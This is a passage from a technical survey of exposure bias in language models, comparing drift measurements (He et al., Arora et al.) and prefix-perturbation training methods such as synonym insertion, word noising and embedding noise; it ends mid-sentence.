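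The theorem covers training with random replacement, because the learner knows the true distribution up to the current position. It can draw true prefixes, alter them, draw the true next token, and choose the rule for that position that minimizes the loss. Insertion, which Cen and colleagues mainly use, makes the prefix longer, so the rule for position 12 may train on a token that was originally tenth. The theorem still applies, because the learner already knows the distribution of the tenth token when it reaches position 12. Deletion makes the prefix shorter, so the rule for position 10 may train on a token that was originally twelfth. This gives the learner information about later positions that it doesn't have under the theorem, so the proof doesn't cover deletion, though seeing a few tokens ahead seems unlikely to be enough to guess a long string.

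All of this assumes that each position has its own parameters, as the theorem does. Transformers don't satisfy this assumption, with or without perturbation.

Cen and colleagues also perturb the prefix during generation, so the text is drawn from an average of the original model's predictions over many altered prefixes. This average may not belong to the original model class, and the best model in the new class could be closer to human text than the best in the old one, or further from it. The barrier limits how far training falls short of the best model within a class, but not how much changing the class could gain. Cen and colleagues' guarantees about unfamiliar prefixes don't show whether the new class is better, because they cover a single next-token prediction rather than the error of a whole text.

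The theorem implies that no general proof can show that training-only perturbation avoids linear amplification, at least for replacement and insertion. But it establishes only that a bad class exists, so perturbation could still help a particular network trained on English, by a constant factor or by more.

A more serious limitation is that Hellinger distance does not account for recovery. A text that no human would write has $P(x)=0$, so it adds its full probability $Q(x)$ to the squared distance, however sensible its later sentences are. In the two-state model, a 200-token text leaves the support at least once with probability 0.87. If "off the support" means exactly text that no human would write, the squared distance is at least 0.87 in every row of the table, including the row where only 2 percent of tokens are bad. The main hope for perturbed prefixes is that they raise the return rate,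 but these theorems might not reflect even a large increase. Readers would notice the improvement, so the return rate is worth measuring in trained models.

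## Measurements of drift in trained models

A generated text that gets worse as it goes on is weak evidence of exposure bias, because the later parts may simply be harder to write well. He and colleagues measured the variety of generated passages with backward BLEU, which is roughly the share of short word sequences in human text that also appear in generated text. The score was 0.380 for passages that followed 20 tokens of a model's own writing and 0.299 for those that followed 60. When the preceding tokens came from real Wikipedia articles, the score fell almost as much, from 0.381 to 0.301.

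A useful measurement holds the position fixed and changes only whether a human or the model wrote the prefix. Researchers can score the continuations as text, using a large sample of human text as the reference. This is easy, but even after a human prefix, 19 of the 20 tokens in a 20-token scored passage follow at least one token the model generated. Researchers can instead compare the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones. This isolates the effect of the prefix, but the true probabilities after a model-written prefix are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them with a second language model.

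Researchers can also damage a human-written prefix on purpose and track the model's output from there. This measures how fast the model recovers, which is the return rate of the two-state model, but not how often the model damages its own text.

### Swapping the prefix

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021, first posted in 2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of 120-token text: a real article, a real opening followed by 100 tokens generated by the model, a real article with its words shuffled, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

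He et al. compared a model's continuations of real text, its own text, shuffled words and random words. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between the continuations of real and model-written text. One test article was about an air vice marshal named Frank Headlam. Continuing the real text, the model wrote that Headlam had commanded a squadron and won a promotion. Continuing its own text, it made him a chief flying instructor. Shuffled words still led to ordinary sentences about wing commanders, and random words led to a grammatical but absurd sentence about a party official who died of "mild cancer of the left foot". He et al. called the model's return to normal sentences after garbled text "self-recovery".

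They then replaced impressions with ratios. The first, EB-M, covers quality and diversity:

$$\text{EB-M}=\frac{\text{score of continuations after human prefixes}}{\text{score of continuations after the model's own prefixes}}.$$

A value of 1.05 means that human prefixes improve the score by five percent. Every text began with 20 human-written tokens, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens and a scored continuation of 20 tokens. The scores included BLEU, NIST and METEOR for quality, and backward BLEU for diversity. The researchers held back half of their training corpus as reference text.

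The other ratio, EB-C, covers consistency with the prefix. It compares the model's next-token distribution $Q$ with the true one $P$, using a distance $d$ between distributions:

$$\text{EB-C}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\big]}.$$

One choice for $d$ is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The model that begins texts with "chess" ten times too often has an error of 0 after "cats" and 0.4 after "chess". Its average error is 0.004 over real prefixes and 0.04 over the prefixes it generates, so EB-C is 10.

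To compute EB-C, He and colleagues needed a true distribution, so they used that of their 16-layer model and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from it. The table gives some of their results. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 60-token prefix | 100-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
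| EB-M, METEOR | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.004 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

In the last two rows, the prefixes are shuffled human text instead of the model's own output. The model's own prefixes worsened its scores by one or two percent at most, while shuffled ones worsened them far more. So the metrics can detect a bad prefix, and the model's own prefixes were not bad enough to matter much.

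He et al. conclude that the loss in quality is limited and doesn't seem to grow with length. The first conclusion is well supported, but their own data contain an exception to the second. The backward BLEU ratio rises from 1.002 to 1.010, with error bars of 0.002 to 0.004. The rise is tiny, but early error accumulation would look like this, and a 100-token prefix is too short to show whether it would continue.

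The 4-layer model was also poor, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia text, compared with 24 for the model it learned from. Even after true prefixes, its total variation distance from the true distribution was about 0.3. EB-C divides by this error, and such a large divisor pulls the ratio towards 1, so a better model with the same absolute harm would have a higher EB-C. But the absolute harm was also small, at no more than 0.003.

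In the 2019 version, He and colleagues also asked whether a high EB-C is plausible. They built a two-token model by hand that scores 1.8 because it begins with the token "A" too often and predicts badly after it. They doubt that maximum likelihood would produce such a model, because if it predicts badly after "A", then "A" was probably rare in the training data, and the model would have learned to write "A" rarely. This argument is good for models that lack data, but it is weaker when the architecture can't represent the true distribution, because then frequency in the data doesn't necessarily determine where the errors fall.

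**Human ratings.** He and colleagues had 130 crowd workers rate continuations from 0 to 5, with 250 passages per condition and five ratings per passage. The workers scored quality before they saw the prefix, so mistakes in the prefix would not affect the score.

| Prefix length | Quality, human prefix | Quality, model prefix | Consistency, human prefix | Consistency, model prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
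| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The quality gap is about one percent and the consistency gap about three percent, and neither widens. The consistency scores also disadvantage the model's prefixes, because it is hard to write a sensible continuation of a passage that makes little sense. In a separate round with top-k sampling, quality after model-written prefixes rose to between 4.21 and 4.42. Changing the decoding rule raised quality by half a point or more, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for swapping in human prefixes. Comparisons across rounds of crowd ratings are rough, but this difference is large.

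When the researchers replaced 30 percent of the tokens in a human prefix with random ones, EB-M showed a loss of around ten percent. They then let the model generate text after the damaged prefix before scoring its output. The longer this gap, the smaller the loss on both ratios, for both shuffled and corrupted prefixes. They hypothesize that the model's own prefixes do distort its output, but that recovery keeps the distortion from building up.

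A model can appear to recover from a damaged prefix without using it. He et al. point out that a model that ignores its prefix and draws each word independently has no exposure bias and would pass their tests. A model that ignores the damaged passage and starts on something new would also appear to recover on EB-M, which doesn't measure whether a continuation fits what came before.

### Regret over long texts

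Arora and colleagues used the theory of imitation learning to define exposure bias as a total over the whole text. They add up the forward KL divergence at each position, with prefixes that the model wrote:

$$R(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The regret is the model's total divergence over $l$ tokens, measured on its own prefixes. Let $\epsilon$ be the average divergence per token on true prefixes. If the model did no worse on its own prefixes, the regret would be about $l\epsilon$. The excess error is the percentage by which the regret exceeds this baseline. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 200 tokens, for example, the baseline is 20, so a regret of 28 means an excess error of 40 percent.

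The 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings up to a length of 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia corpus served as an approximation of the true distribution. The excess error grew roughly in proportion to length. It was 70 percent for beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable, and 61 percent for greedy decoding, although the greedy figure is given as above 70 percent in a figure caption in the same work. The excess error was 39 percent for plain sampling, 35 percent for top-k sampling, and 25 percent for sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the output more random.

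Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as growing near-quadratically and say that this validates the theory. If the 39 percent excess for plain sampling applies at 500 tokens and rose steadily up to that point, the total error is 695 times $\epsilon$, compared with 500 times $\epsilon$ without accumulation and up to 250,000 times $\epsilon$ under the quadratic bound. Under the same assumptions, doubling the length from 250 to 500 tokens multiplies the error by about 2.3, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by 4. Errors do build up in these measurements, but their growth is very near the bottom of the range that the theory permits.

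They also tested perplexity as a warning sign of drift. Across text lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on true prefixes, but only 0.40 with the regret per token. The first correlation is near-perfect almost by definition, since log perplexity is that error plus a constant. The weak correlation is expected from the chain-rule identity. But the data points were different text lengths for a single model, so they don't show whether models with lower perplexity drift less, which is what a developer would like to know.

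The weakest part of the design is the use of a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in for the true distribution. After an odd prefix, the stand-in is extrapolating too. Two closely related networks may extrapolate in the same way, which makes the divergence low even where a human reader would see nonsense. This could help explain why the most random decoding rule had the lowest excess error. The divergence can also be too high. The tested model was not fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so when its text departs from encyclopedia style, some of the disagreement reflects the stand-in's fine-tuning rather than a fault in the text.

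A later thesis, *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024), added another account of why greedy decoding fails. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities. It stays within a narrow, flat band on human text and randomly sampled text, but not on text from greedy decoding or beam search. Arora built a decoder that samples only when entropy rises above the band and otherwise takes the most probable token. The decoder produced more fluent text than other decoding rules. This is further evidence that much of the degeneration comes from the decoding rule.

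### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies looked at different things, and the conflict is smaller than their conclusions suggest.

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Ratio of scores or errors at one position | Total error up to a given length |
| Stand-in for the truth | Held-out human text, or the model that generated the training data | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
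| Distance | Total variation and Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
| Length | Prefixes up to 100 tokens | Texts up to 512 tokens |
| Decoding | Plain sampling, with top-k as a check | Greedy, beam search and several kinds of sampling |
| Result | Loss of 0 to 3 percent, with almost no growth | Excess of 39 percent under plain sampling, growing with length |

The difference in length accounts for much of the gap. If the excess under plain sampling rises in proportion to length and reaches 39 percent at 500 tokens, it is about 8 percent at 100 tokens, which is still several times what He and colleagues found at that length.

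The choice of distance probably accounts for some of the rest. Suppose the true distribution gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.0001. That word adds 0.69 to the forward KL divergence but only 0.03 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can never exceed 0.69. Forward KL therefore gives heavy weight to a few severe underestimates, which one would expect after unusual prefixes. Whether they should count so much depends on the use. Someone reading sampled text won't notice that the model gave a good word too little probability unless it wrote a bad word instead.

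The two published experiments conflict on whether a model's excess error keeps growing as it generates more text. If the model returns quickly to normal text, the excess should level off within a few dozen tokens, as the ratios in the swap experiment mostly do. Arora and colleagues found an excess that was still rising after several hundred tokens. These experiments cannot settle the question, because one stops at 100 tokens and the other relies on a doubtful proxy for the ground truth. A swap experiment at 500 tokens, with human ratings, would be a fair test for models of that generation.

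### Translation outside the training domain

He et al. tested open-ended text, and they warn that their method can mislead in translation. In their example, a model translates a German sentence as "We can't just do that", while the reference is "It is impossible for us to do that". Giving the model the words "It is" from the reference helps it predict the rest, so its score against the reference goes up even though its own translation was fine.

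Wang and Sennrich changed the training method and looked for the effect outside the training domain. They trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on medical text and four unfamiliar domains: IT, law, film subtitles and the Koran. They then continued training without teacher forcing, using minimum risk training, in which the model generates several candidate translations and is trained to lower their expected error.

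| | BLEU, medical text | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| With minimum risk training | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

The change made no difference on medical text, where only one or two percent of translations were hallucinations, but it removed about a fifth of the hallucinations on the other domains. The hallucinations are easy to recognize. For example, a line from the Koran warning against those who deny the truth was translated as "Do not drive or use machines", a sentence typical of medicine leaflets.

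For each foreign-domain sentence, Wang and Sennrich computed the probability that the model gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The model preferred the correct translation only for the first few words, and after that it gave both about the same probability. Their explanation is that if the model starts wrongly, the source sentence does not correct it, because the model's later predictions rely on its own previous words. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two probabilities at later positions, and Wang and Sennrich suggest that the model had come to rely more on the source.

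This also explains a long-standing puzzle in translation, that a wider search can give worse results. A wrong start has a low probability, so a narrow search discards it. A search that keeps 50 candidates may retain it, and because the model gives its later words probabilities close to 1, it can end up with the highest overall score. Widening the search from 1 candidate to 50 raised the hallucination rate from 27 to 39 percent. With minimum risk training, the same widening raised it from 24 to 32 percent.

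The experiment is less direct than a prefix swap because minimum risk training not only removes teacher forcing but also trains on whole sentences and on BLEU, and either change could help with unfamiliar text. The word-by-word comparison is stronger evidence, since it shows a model with almost no tendency to recover. This is consistent with the findings on Wikipedia text, because a model continuing an article can recover by writing any sensible sentence, while a translation model has to return to the meaning of one particular source.

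### Distilled models and retrievers

These results, which remain the standard references, are for models from 2019 to 2022 that learned by teacher forcing on comparatively small corpora. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), which is about speech models that judge a speaker's emotion as the audio arrives, ends its summary of the debate with the 2022 work by Arora and colleagues. Newer measurements cover several kinds of small or specialized model.

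In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Because the teacher is the target, measuring regret no longer requires a doubtful stand-in for a human writer. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) used a measure of this type to compare students at different output lengths, including a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Ordinary distillation matches only the final output, while their method also matches the layers in between. It lowered exposure bias substantially without any training on the student's own text. The GPT-2 student's average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 17.2 to 21.1, although either reduced drift or better predictions on true prefixes could explain that gain.

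*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) runs a similar test on models that handle images and text. It sets aside 1,000 training examples with answers of more than 100 tokens and sums the student's divergence from the teacher along the reference answers and along the student's own. The gap between the two totals widens with length, but any steady difference per token would have this effect. If the divergence were 0.10 per token on reference text and 0.12 on the student's own text at every position, the gap would be 2 after 100 tokens and 4 after 200, with no error accumulation. The gap would be evidence that drift compounds only if its slope increased with length.

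Teacher forcing did very little harm in the retrieval system in *S²LMR* (2026), which searches a long document in several steps and adds each passage it picks to the query for the next. One version trained on the correct earlier passages and another on the noisier passages that a model would pick. At the document length used in training, their accuracy was within 0.04 of each other. On longer documents, the version trained on noisy picks got worse faster. Teacher forcing probably does little harm here because, unlike open-ended writing, which involves hundreds of choices and few clear best options, retrieval involves only a few choices, each with a clear best option, so a slightly wrong query rarely changes the result.

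Some evidence from step-by-step reasoning hints against LeCun's argument. Arbuzov and colleagues cite observations, collected by the writer Gwern in 2023, that the error rate of a model's written reasoning falls at certain points in the sequence. Steady accumulation of errors would not easily explain this. But an error rate by position, like the backward BLEU scores, doesn't separate the effect of the prefix from the difficulty of the step. The older experiments may also not apply well to reasoning models because, as Dhakal and colleagues note, methods that train on a model's own output are common for reasoning and reduce exposure bias by design.

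### Clean and self-written context in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of masked positions, guess the masked words, keep the most confident guesses, and repeat until no masks are left. In training, however, they get a correct answer with some words masked and fill the gaps in one step. This is the same mismatch as in autoregressive models, except that the context is scattered words instead of a prefix.

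Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *MemDLM*, measure it with a ratio of two losses. The static loss is the model's loss on the masked words when the visible words come from the reference answer. The sequential loss is its loss on the reference answer when the visible words are ones that it filled in itself, step by step, starting from a fully masked answer. The exposure bias ratio is

$$\mathcal{R}_{EB}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}}}.$$

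The ratio is the sequential loss divided by the static loss at the same stage, so losses of 1.5 and 1.0 give a ratio of 1.5. For a standard model, the ratio rose steeply as the answer filled up. It rose less steeply with the paper's own training method, which simulates several steps of filling in during training and stores what happens in temporary weights. This was true even when the model ran without the temporary weights. The method takes about twice the training time.

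The steep rise probably overstates the harm, for the reason He and colleagues gave about translation. Suppose the reference answer is "It is impossible for us to do that" and the model has filled in "We can't" at the start. The sequential loss then penalizes the model for not predicting "impossible for us", which no longer fits. The reference applies less as the model fills in more words, so the ratio would rise towards the end even for a model that writes excellent answers. The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable than the level of either curve, because the same distortion affects both. A fairer numerator would use a second model to judge what should follow the words already in place, as EB-C does.

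### Injected noise in music models

In *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) measured how noise in the input affects a model's loss. They used MusicGen, a family of autoregressive models with 300 million to 3.3 billion parameters that represent sound as 20-millisecond tokens. They replaced between 5 and 200 tokens in 15-second clips with white noise, starting at the fifth second, and computed the loss on each token given everything before it.

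When a burst of noise interrupted the music, the loss spiked for about five tokens (a tenth of a second). It then dropped and stayed low until the noise ended, regardless of the preceding music. When the music resumed, the loss moved around its normal level but varied far more from token to token. Longer bursts lowered the loss of the whole clip, because noise is easier to predict than music once the model has adapted to it. The correlation between noise length and change in loss was stronger than −0.85. Shuffling the order of the music produced a similar spike and adaptation, and the total loss stayed close to normal for long shuffles.

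Li and colleagues connect this to exposure bias, which is partly right. Their models generated nothing in these tests, because the researchers supplied every token, including the real music after the noise. During generation, no real music would follow to help the model recover. The low loss during the noise suggests that a model generating from that point would keep producing noise, the opposite of the self-recovery that He and colleagues saw in text. The kind of damage may explain the difference. Shuffled words contain no simple pattern to continue, so the model returns to ordinary sentences, whereas steady noise is a pattern that a model can easily continue. Loops in greedily decoded text may persist for the same reason.

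The music results also rule out a convenient measure of drift, the model's loss on its own output. Once a model has settled into a bad pattern, it assigns that pattern high probability, so its loss can be lowest where its output is worst.

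## How training prefixes are perturbed

He and colleagues damaged human-written prefixes to see how a trained model would continue them. In prefix perturbation, the training program changes a few tokens of a human-written prefix, gives the altered prefix to the model, and scores the model on how well it predicts the token the human author wrote next. This is meant to teach the model to return to normal text after a mistake.

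The perturbation distribution $T$ gives the probability $T(\tilde x_{<t}\mid x_{<t})$ that a true prefix $x_{<t}$ becomes the altered prefix $\tilde x_{<t}$, which may be longer or shorter. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and $T$ independently replaces each token with probability 0.1, drawing the replacement uniformly from the vocabulary. The prefix "cats chase" then stays intact about 81 percent of the time and becomes "cats chess" about nine times in a million. If $T$ only replaced tokens with synonyms, it would never produce "cats chess".

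To specify $T$, a developer must choose how many tokens to alter, how to alter them, and where any new tokens come from. Separately from $T$, the developer must decide whether altered tokens also serve as prediction targets and whether to perturb prefixes during generation too.

### The operations on one sentence

The example sentence is "The old dog slept near the fire", and the token to predict is "fire" in every row.

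| Operation | Prefix the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | The old dog slept near the |
| Replace, uniform draw from the vocabulary | The old turbine slept near the |
| Replace, draw by word frequency | The old of slept near the |
| Replace with a synonym | The old hound slept near the |
| Replace with a broader term | The old animal slept near the |
| Insert a synonym of a random word | The old dog slept near hound the |
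| Delete | The old slept near the |
| Swap two words | The old slept dog near the |
| Mask | The old _ slept near the |
| Character noise | The old dgo slept near the |
| Embedding noise | The old dog slept near the, with a small shift in the numbers that represent each word |

Insertion adds a word to the prefix and keeps every original one, so a model could predict as well as before by learning to ignore the added word. Replacement removes a word and puts a wrong one in its place. Masking also removes a word but leaves a blank that marks the gap. This trains the model to cope with missing words, but a model never reads blanks when it generates text, and its own mistakes are wrong words.

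Most of these rows alter one token in six, or about 17 percent. Cen and colleagues alter 2.5 percent, or one in 40. A developer can alter exactly that share of each text or alter each token independently with that probability. With an independent probability of 2.5 percent, 60 percent of 20-token prefixes stay unaltered but only 8 percent of 100-token prefixes do, so predictions late in a text nearly always follow at least one altered token.

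### From word dropout to embedding noise

Perturbed prefixes were first used for reasons that had little to do with exposure bias. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) used them to weaken a model on purpose. The model was a recurrent network meant to write each sentence from a single vector that summarized its content, but it predicted so well from the preceding words that it ignored the vector. Bowman and colleagues therefore replaced a random fraction of those words with a generic "unknown word" token, a variant of word dropout. In most of their experiments the fraction was 75 percent, thirty times what Cen and colleagues use. At 100 percent, the network could use only the vector and the number of words it had already produced.

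In *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (2017), Xie, Wang and colleagues added noise to prefixes to make better use of limited data. They replaced words either with a blank or with words drawn according to their frequency, and showed that both schemes correspond to the smoothing of counts in older models. They also noted that Bengio and colleagues had tried replacing words with ones drawn uniformly at random for image captions in 2015, and had reported a slight improvement without examining why.

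Xie and colleagues then let the noise depend on the word. Their rate for a word $w$ is

$$\gamma(w)=\gamma_0\cdot\frac{\text{number of different words that follow } w}{\text{number of times } w \text{ occurs}}.$$

With $\gamma_0=0.2$, a word that occurs 100 times and precedes 80 different words is replaced with probability 0.16. If "Humpty" occurs 50 times and "Dumpty" always follows it, "Humpty" is replaced with probability 0.004, because replacing it would destroy a nearly certain prediction. The method draws replacement words in proportion to the number of different words they follow. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it makes a poor replacement elsewhere and is rarely drawn.

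In this last scheme they altered the prediction targets as well as the prefixes, because Kneser–Ney, the smoothing method they were imitating, adjusts both. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues that adding noise to the prefix alone can be justified as smoothing only in select cases, such as when the noise rate is constant and replacements are drawn by word frequency.

Xie and colleagues drew new noise on each pass through the training data, so the network had no fixed set of corrupted texts to memorize. At test time they used clean text. They acknowledged that matching the training objective would require averaging predictions over several corrupted copies, but clean input worked well and needed no extra computation.

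In *GenAug*, Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2020) used these operations to fine-tune GPT-2, a pretrained transformer, on 50,000 Yelp reviews, about one percent of the full collection, along with altered copies. Some copies had 5 or 10 percent of their words inserted, deleted or swapped. In others, they replaced up to three keywords with synonyms, narrower terms or broader terms from WordNet, a lexical database. Another method scrambled characters inside words, turning "sick" into "seick", but only in the first half of a review, which served as the prompt.

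Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change the meaning of a sentence. In one of their examples, a reviewer praised a restaurant's bread pudding, and the synonym version praised its "scratch pud". "Scratch" and "bread" are both slang for money, and the method did not check which sense of "bread" the reviewer meant. Replacing the words with broader terms gave "baked goods dish", which is clumsy but accurate. Since some of the new words will be wrong in context, "synonym-like substitution" is a better name for these methods than "synonym substitution".

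Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on entire reviews, so the model also had to predict most of the words they altered. Even the scrambled prompts served as targets. At generation time the model received clean prompts.

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, left the words alone and perturbed their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its input tokens. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, they drew one random value between −1 and 1 for each of the $Ld$ numbers, multiplied the values by

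$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}},$$

and added the results to the embeddings. The rest of the training step was ordinary: the network predicted from the noisy embeddings, and the loss compared its predictions with the clean targets. They used the method to fine-tune models on instructions and their answers, and switched the noise off for generation.

In this formula α is a scale, while in the other methods it is a fraction of tokens. A uniform value between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3, so the noise for the whole text has a norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$, or 2.9 for α = 5, however long the text is. Each token's embedding therefore moves less in longer texts, by about 0.41 in a 50-token text and 0.13 in a 512-token text.

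Jain and colleagues checked whether the noise was large enough to turn one word into another by adding it to 5,200 training examples and finding the nearest real token to each shifted embedding. No token changed at the settings they used, which went up to α = 15, so the model never trained on a prefix with a wrong word in it. A few tokens changed once α reached 25. The researchers say they have no conclusive explanation for the noise's effect, but suggest that it keeps the model from overfitting to the exact wording of a small dataset. That would make it a regularizer of the kind Schmidt described, and any protection against the model's own mistakes would be a side effect.

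### Inserted synonyms, in training and generation

Cen and colleagues make the perturbation a permanent part of the model. Data augmentation alters only the training text, whereas their method also alters the prefix every time the model predicts a token during generation. The training procedure, as they state it, has five steps:

1. Take a text from the corpus and a position $t$ in it.
2. Choose some tokens of the prefix at random, generate a synonym for each, and insert the synonyms at random positions in the prefix.
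3. Repeat the second step, with new random choices, until there are $m$ altered prefixes.
4. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true token $x_t$ after each altered prefix, and average the results.
5. Add up these averages over all positions and texts, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the total.

Cen and colleagues inserted synonyms into the training prefixes, possibly far from the original words, which all stayed in place. They also tried replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random.

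The fourth step approximates the log-likelihood. The model that Cen and colleagues define gives each token its average probability over altered prefixes, so its exact log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average. The procedure instead averages the logarithms, which never gives a higher value. If the true token has probability 0.4 after one altered prefix and 0.1 after another, the exact value is $\log 0.25=-1.39$, while the average of the logarithms is −1.61. Averaging the logarithms takes less computation, and raising this lower bound tends to raise the likelihood too.

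The code departs further from the stated procedure. To stay compatible with ordinary training programs, Cen and colleagues perturb the whole corpus once, before training, instead of drawing a new perturbation at each position. A transformer can compute the loss for every position of a 256-token text in one pass because each prefix contains the one before it. Perturbing each prefix separately would break this nesting and require up to 256 passes. They perturb the corpus with an intensity of 0.025, then train on the original and the altered copy in the usual way. The model without perturbation trains on two clean copies, so any gain cannot come from longer training. They chose 0.025 after trying seven values from 0.00625 to 0.4 and scoring the generated text on WebText, a collection of web pages that is also one of their test sets.

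Perturbing whole texts changes what the model learns to predict. In the stated procedure, an inserted "hound" appears only in prefixes. In an altered copy of the corpus, the sentence reads "The old dog slept near hound the fire", and ordinary training treats every token as a target. The model learns to write "the" after "near hound", which is the recovery the method is meant to teach. It also learns to write "hound" after "The old dog slept near", unless the program leaves inserted tokens out of the loss.

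Inserting synonyms throughout the text also trains the model to produce them, though the effect is small. With an intensity of 0.025 and one clean copy for each altered one, inserted synonyms make up about 1.2 percent of all targets. A model that reproduced this mixture perfectly would write a stray synonym about once every 80 tokens. Deletion does not have this side effect, because every remaining word is one the author wrote and the stated method could also have required each prediction. Whole-text deletion is therefore closer to the stated method than whole-text insertion or replacement.

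Generation works as follows:

1. Start with the user's prompt as the running text.
2. Draw an altered copy of the running text from $T$.
3. Draw the next token from the model's distribution after the altered copy.
4. Add this token to the unaltered running text and discard the altered copy.
5. Repeat from the second step until the model produces the end-of-sequence token.

Each inserted synonym is discarded after one prediction, so insertions do not accumulate as the text gets longer. One altered copy of the prefix per step is enough for exact sampling, because drawing a prefix from $T$ and then a token from the model selects each token with its average probability over altered prefixes. Calculating that probability, which perplexity requires, would take many copies.

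The fresh copy requires extra computation. A language model normally stores its computations for earlier tokens and processes only the newest one, so it processes 99 tokens in all to write 80 tokens after a 20-token prompt. Starting again from the beginning of the text at every step would mean processing 4,760 tokens, not counting the insertions. Reusing the computations up to the first insertion would reduce that number.

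For experiments on artificial data, Cen and colleagues needed a substitute for synonyms, since made-up tokens have no meanings. They generated texts in which each token depends only on the one before it, using a known table of probabilities. A token counted as a synonym at a given position if its probability after the preceding token and the following token's probability after it were both more than twice the uniform probability, or above 0.04 for a vocabulary of 50. This definition treats words that fit the same slot as synonyms, so "cat" would be a synonym of "dog" in "the old dog slept". It also requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for real text.

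### Unseen prompts and the model's own mistakes

Cen and colleagues argue that their method helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar prompts, which they regard as the normal case. Training on altered versions of a familiar prefix should help with unfamiliar prefixes that are close to it. They prove several guarantees about such prefixes and cite research suggesting that people understand and produce sentences much as usual when one word replaces another of similar meaning.

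In exposure bias, the model's own mistakes produce the same kind of prefix. Once a model has written "cats chess", it has to predict the next word after a prefix that no training text contains. The network receives only the tokens, so it computes the same distribution whether the model or a user wrote them. A method that improves predictions just outside the training support should therefore also raise the return rate after a mistake.

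How much perturbation helps depends on whether the perturbations resemble the model's own errors. An inserted synonym usually breaks the grammar of its sentence, and it is surrounded by about 40 intact human words that indicate how to continue. A model's own errors tend to be fluent, and its later sentences often agree with them. When He and colleagues' model falsely described Frank Headlam as a chief flying instructor, the statement was grammatical and no nearby sentence contradicted it. After a few hundred tokens of generation, the prompt is the only human text in the prefix.

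Random alterations probably help more with isolated errors, such as an odd word drawn by unbiased sampling, than with slow drift or repetitive loops. Altering more of the prefix would not fix this, since text with 40 percent random words looks even less like a model's writing. Scheduled sampling produces prefixes closer to a model's writing because it takes the replacement tokens from the model itself.

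### Perturbations that the model learns

All the rules above are fixed in advance, and most treat every context alike. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network that learns how to perturb.

The method perturbs the prefix embeddings $X_{<t}$, as NEFTune does. At each prediction, the program draws a vector $w$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution (64 numbers in the experiments on real text). The perturbation network summarizes the prefix, combines the summary with $w$, and outputs a shift $W$ for the embeddings. The language model then predicts the next token from $X_{<t}+W$. The random numbers make the shift different every time, and its dependence on the prefix lets the network disturb some words and contexts more than others. During generation,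 the program draws new random numbers for every token and adds each new token to the unaltered text, as in the earlier method. The shift applies only to the input, so the prediction targets stay clean.

The exact likelihood of a token is now an average over all possible values of $w$, which cannot be computed. The simplest substitute is again to average logarithms over a few draws, but this penalizes predictions that vary with the shift. Suppose the next word in the data is "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 under one shift and 0.1 under another, equally likely shift. Its average prediction is right, but its average log loss is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 0.5 under both shifts. Training on this loss therefore pushes the model towards making the same prediction whatever the shift, which would make the perturbation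 pointless.

Cen, Gu and colleagues remove this pressure with a debiasing term. For each true token $x_t$, the program draws a second, independent shift $\widetilde W$ and samples a token $\tilde x_t$ from the model under it. It then computes

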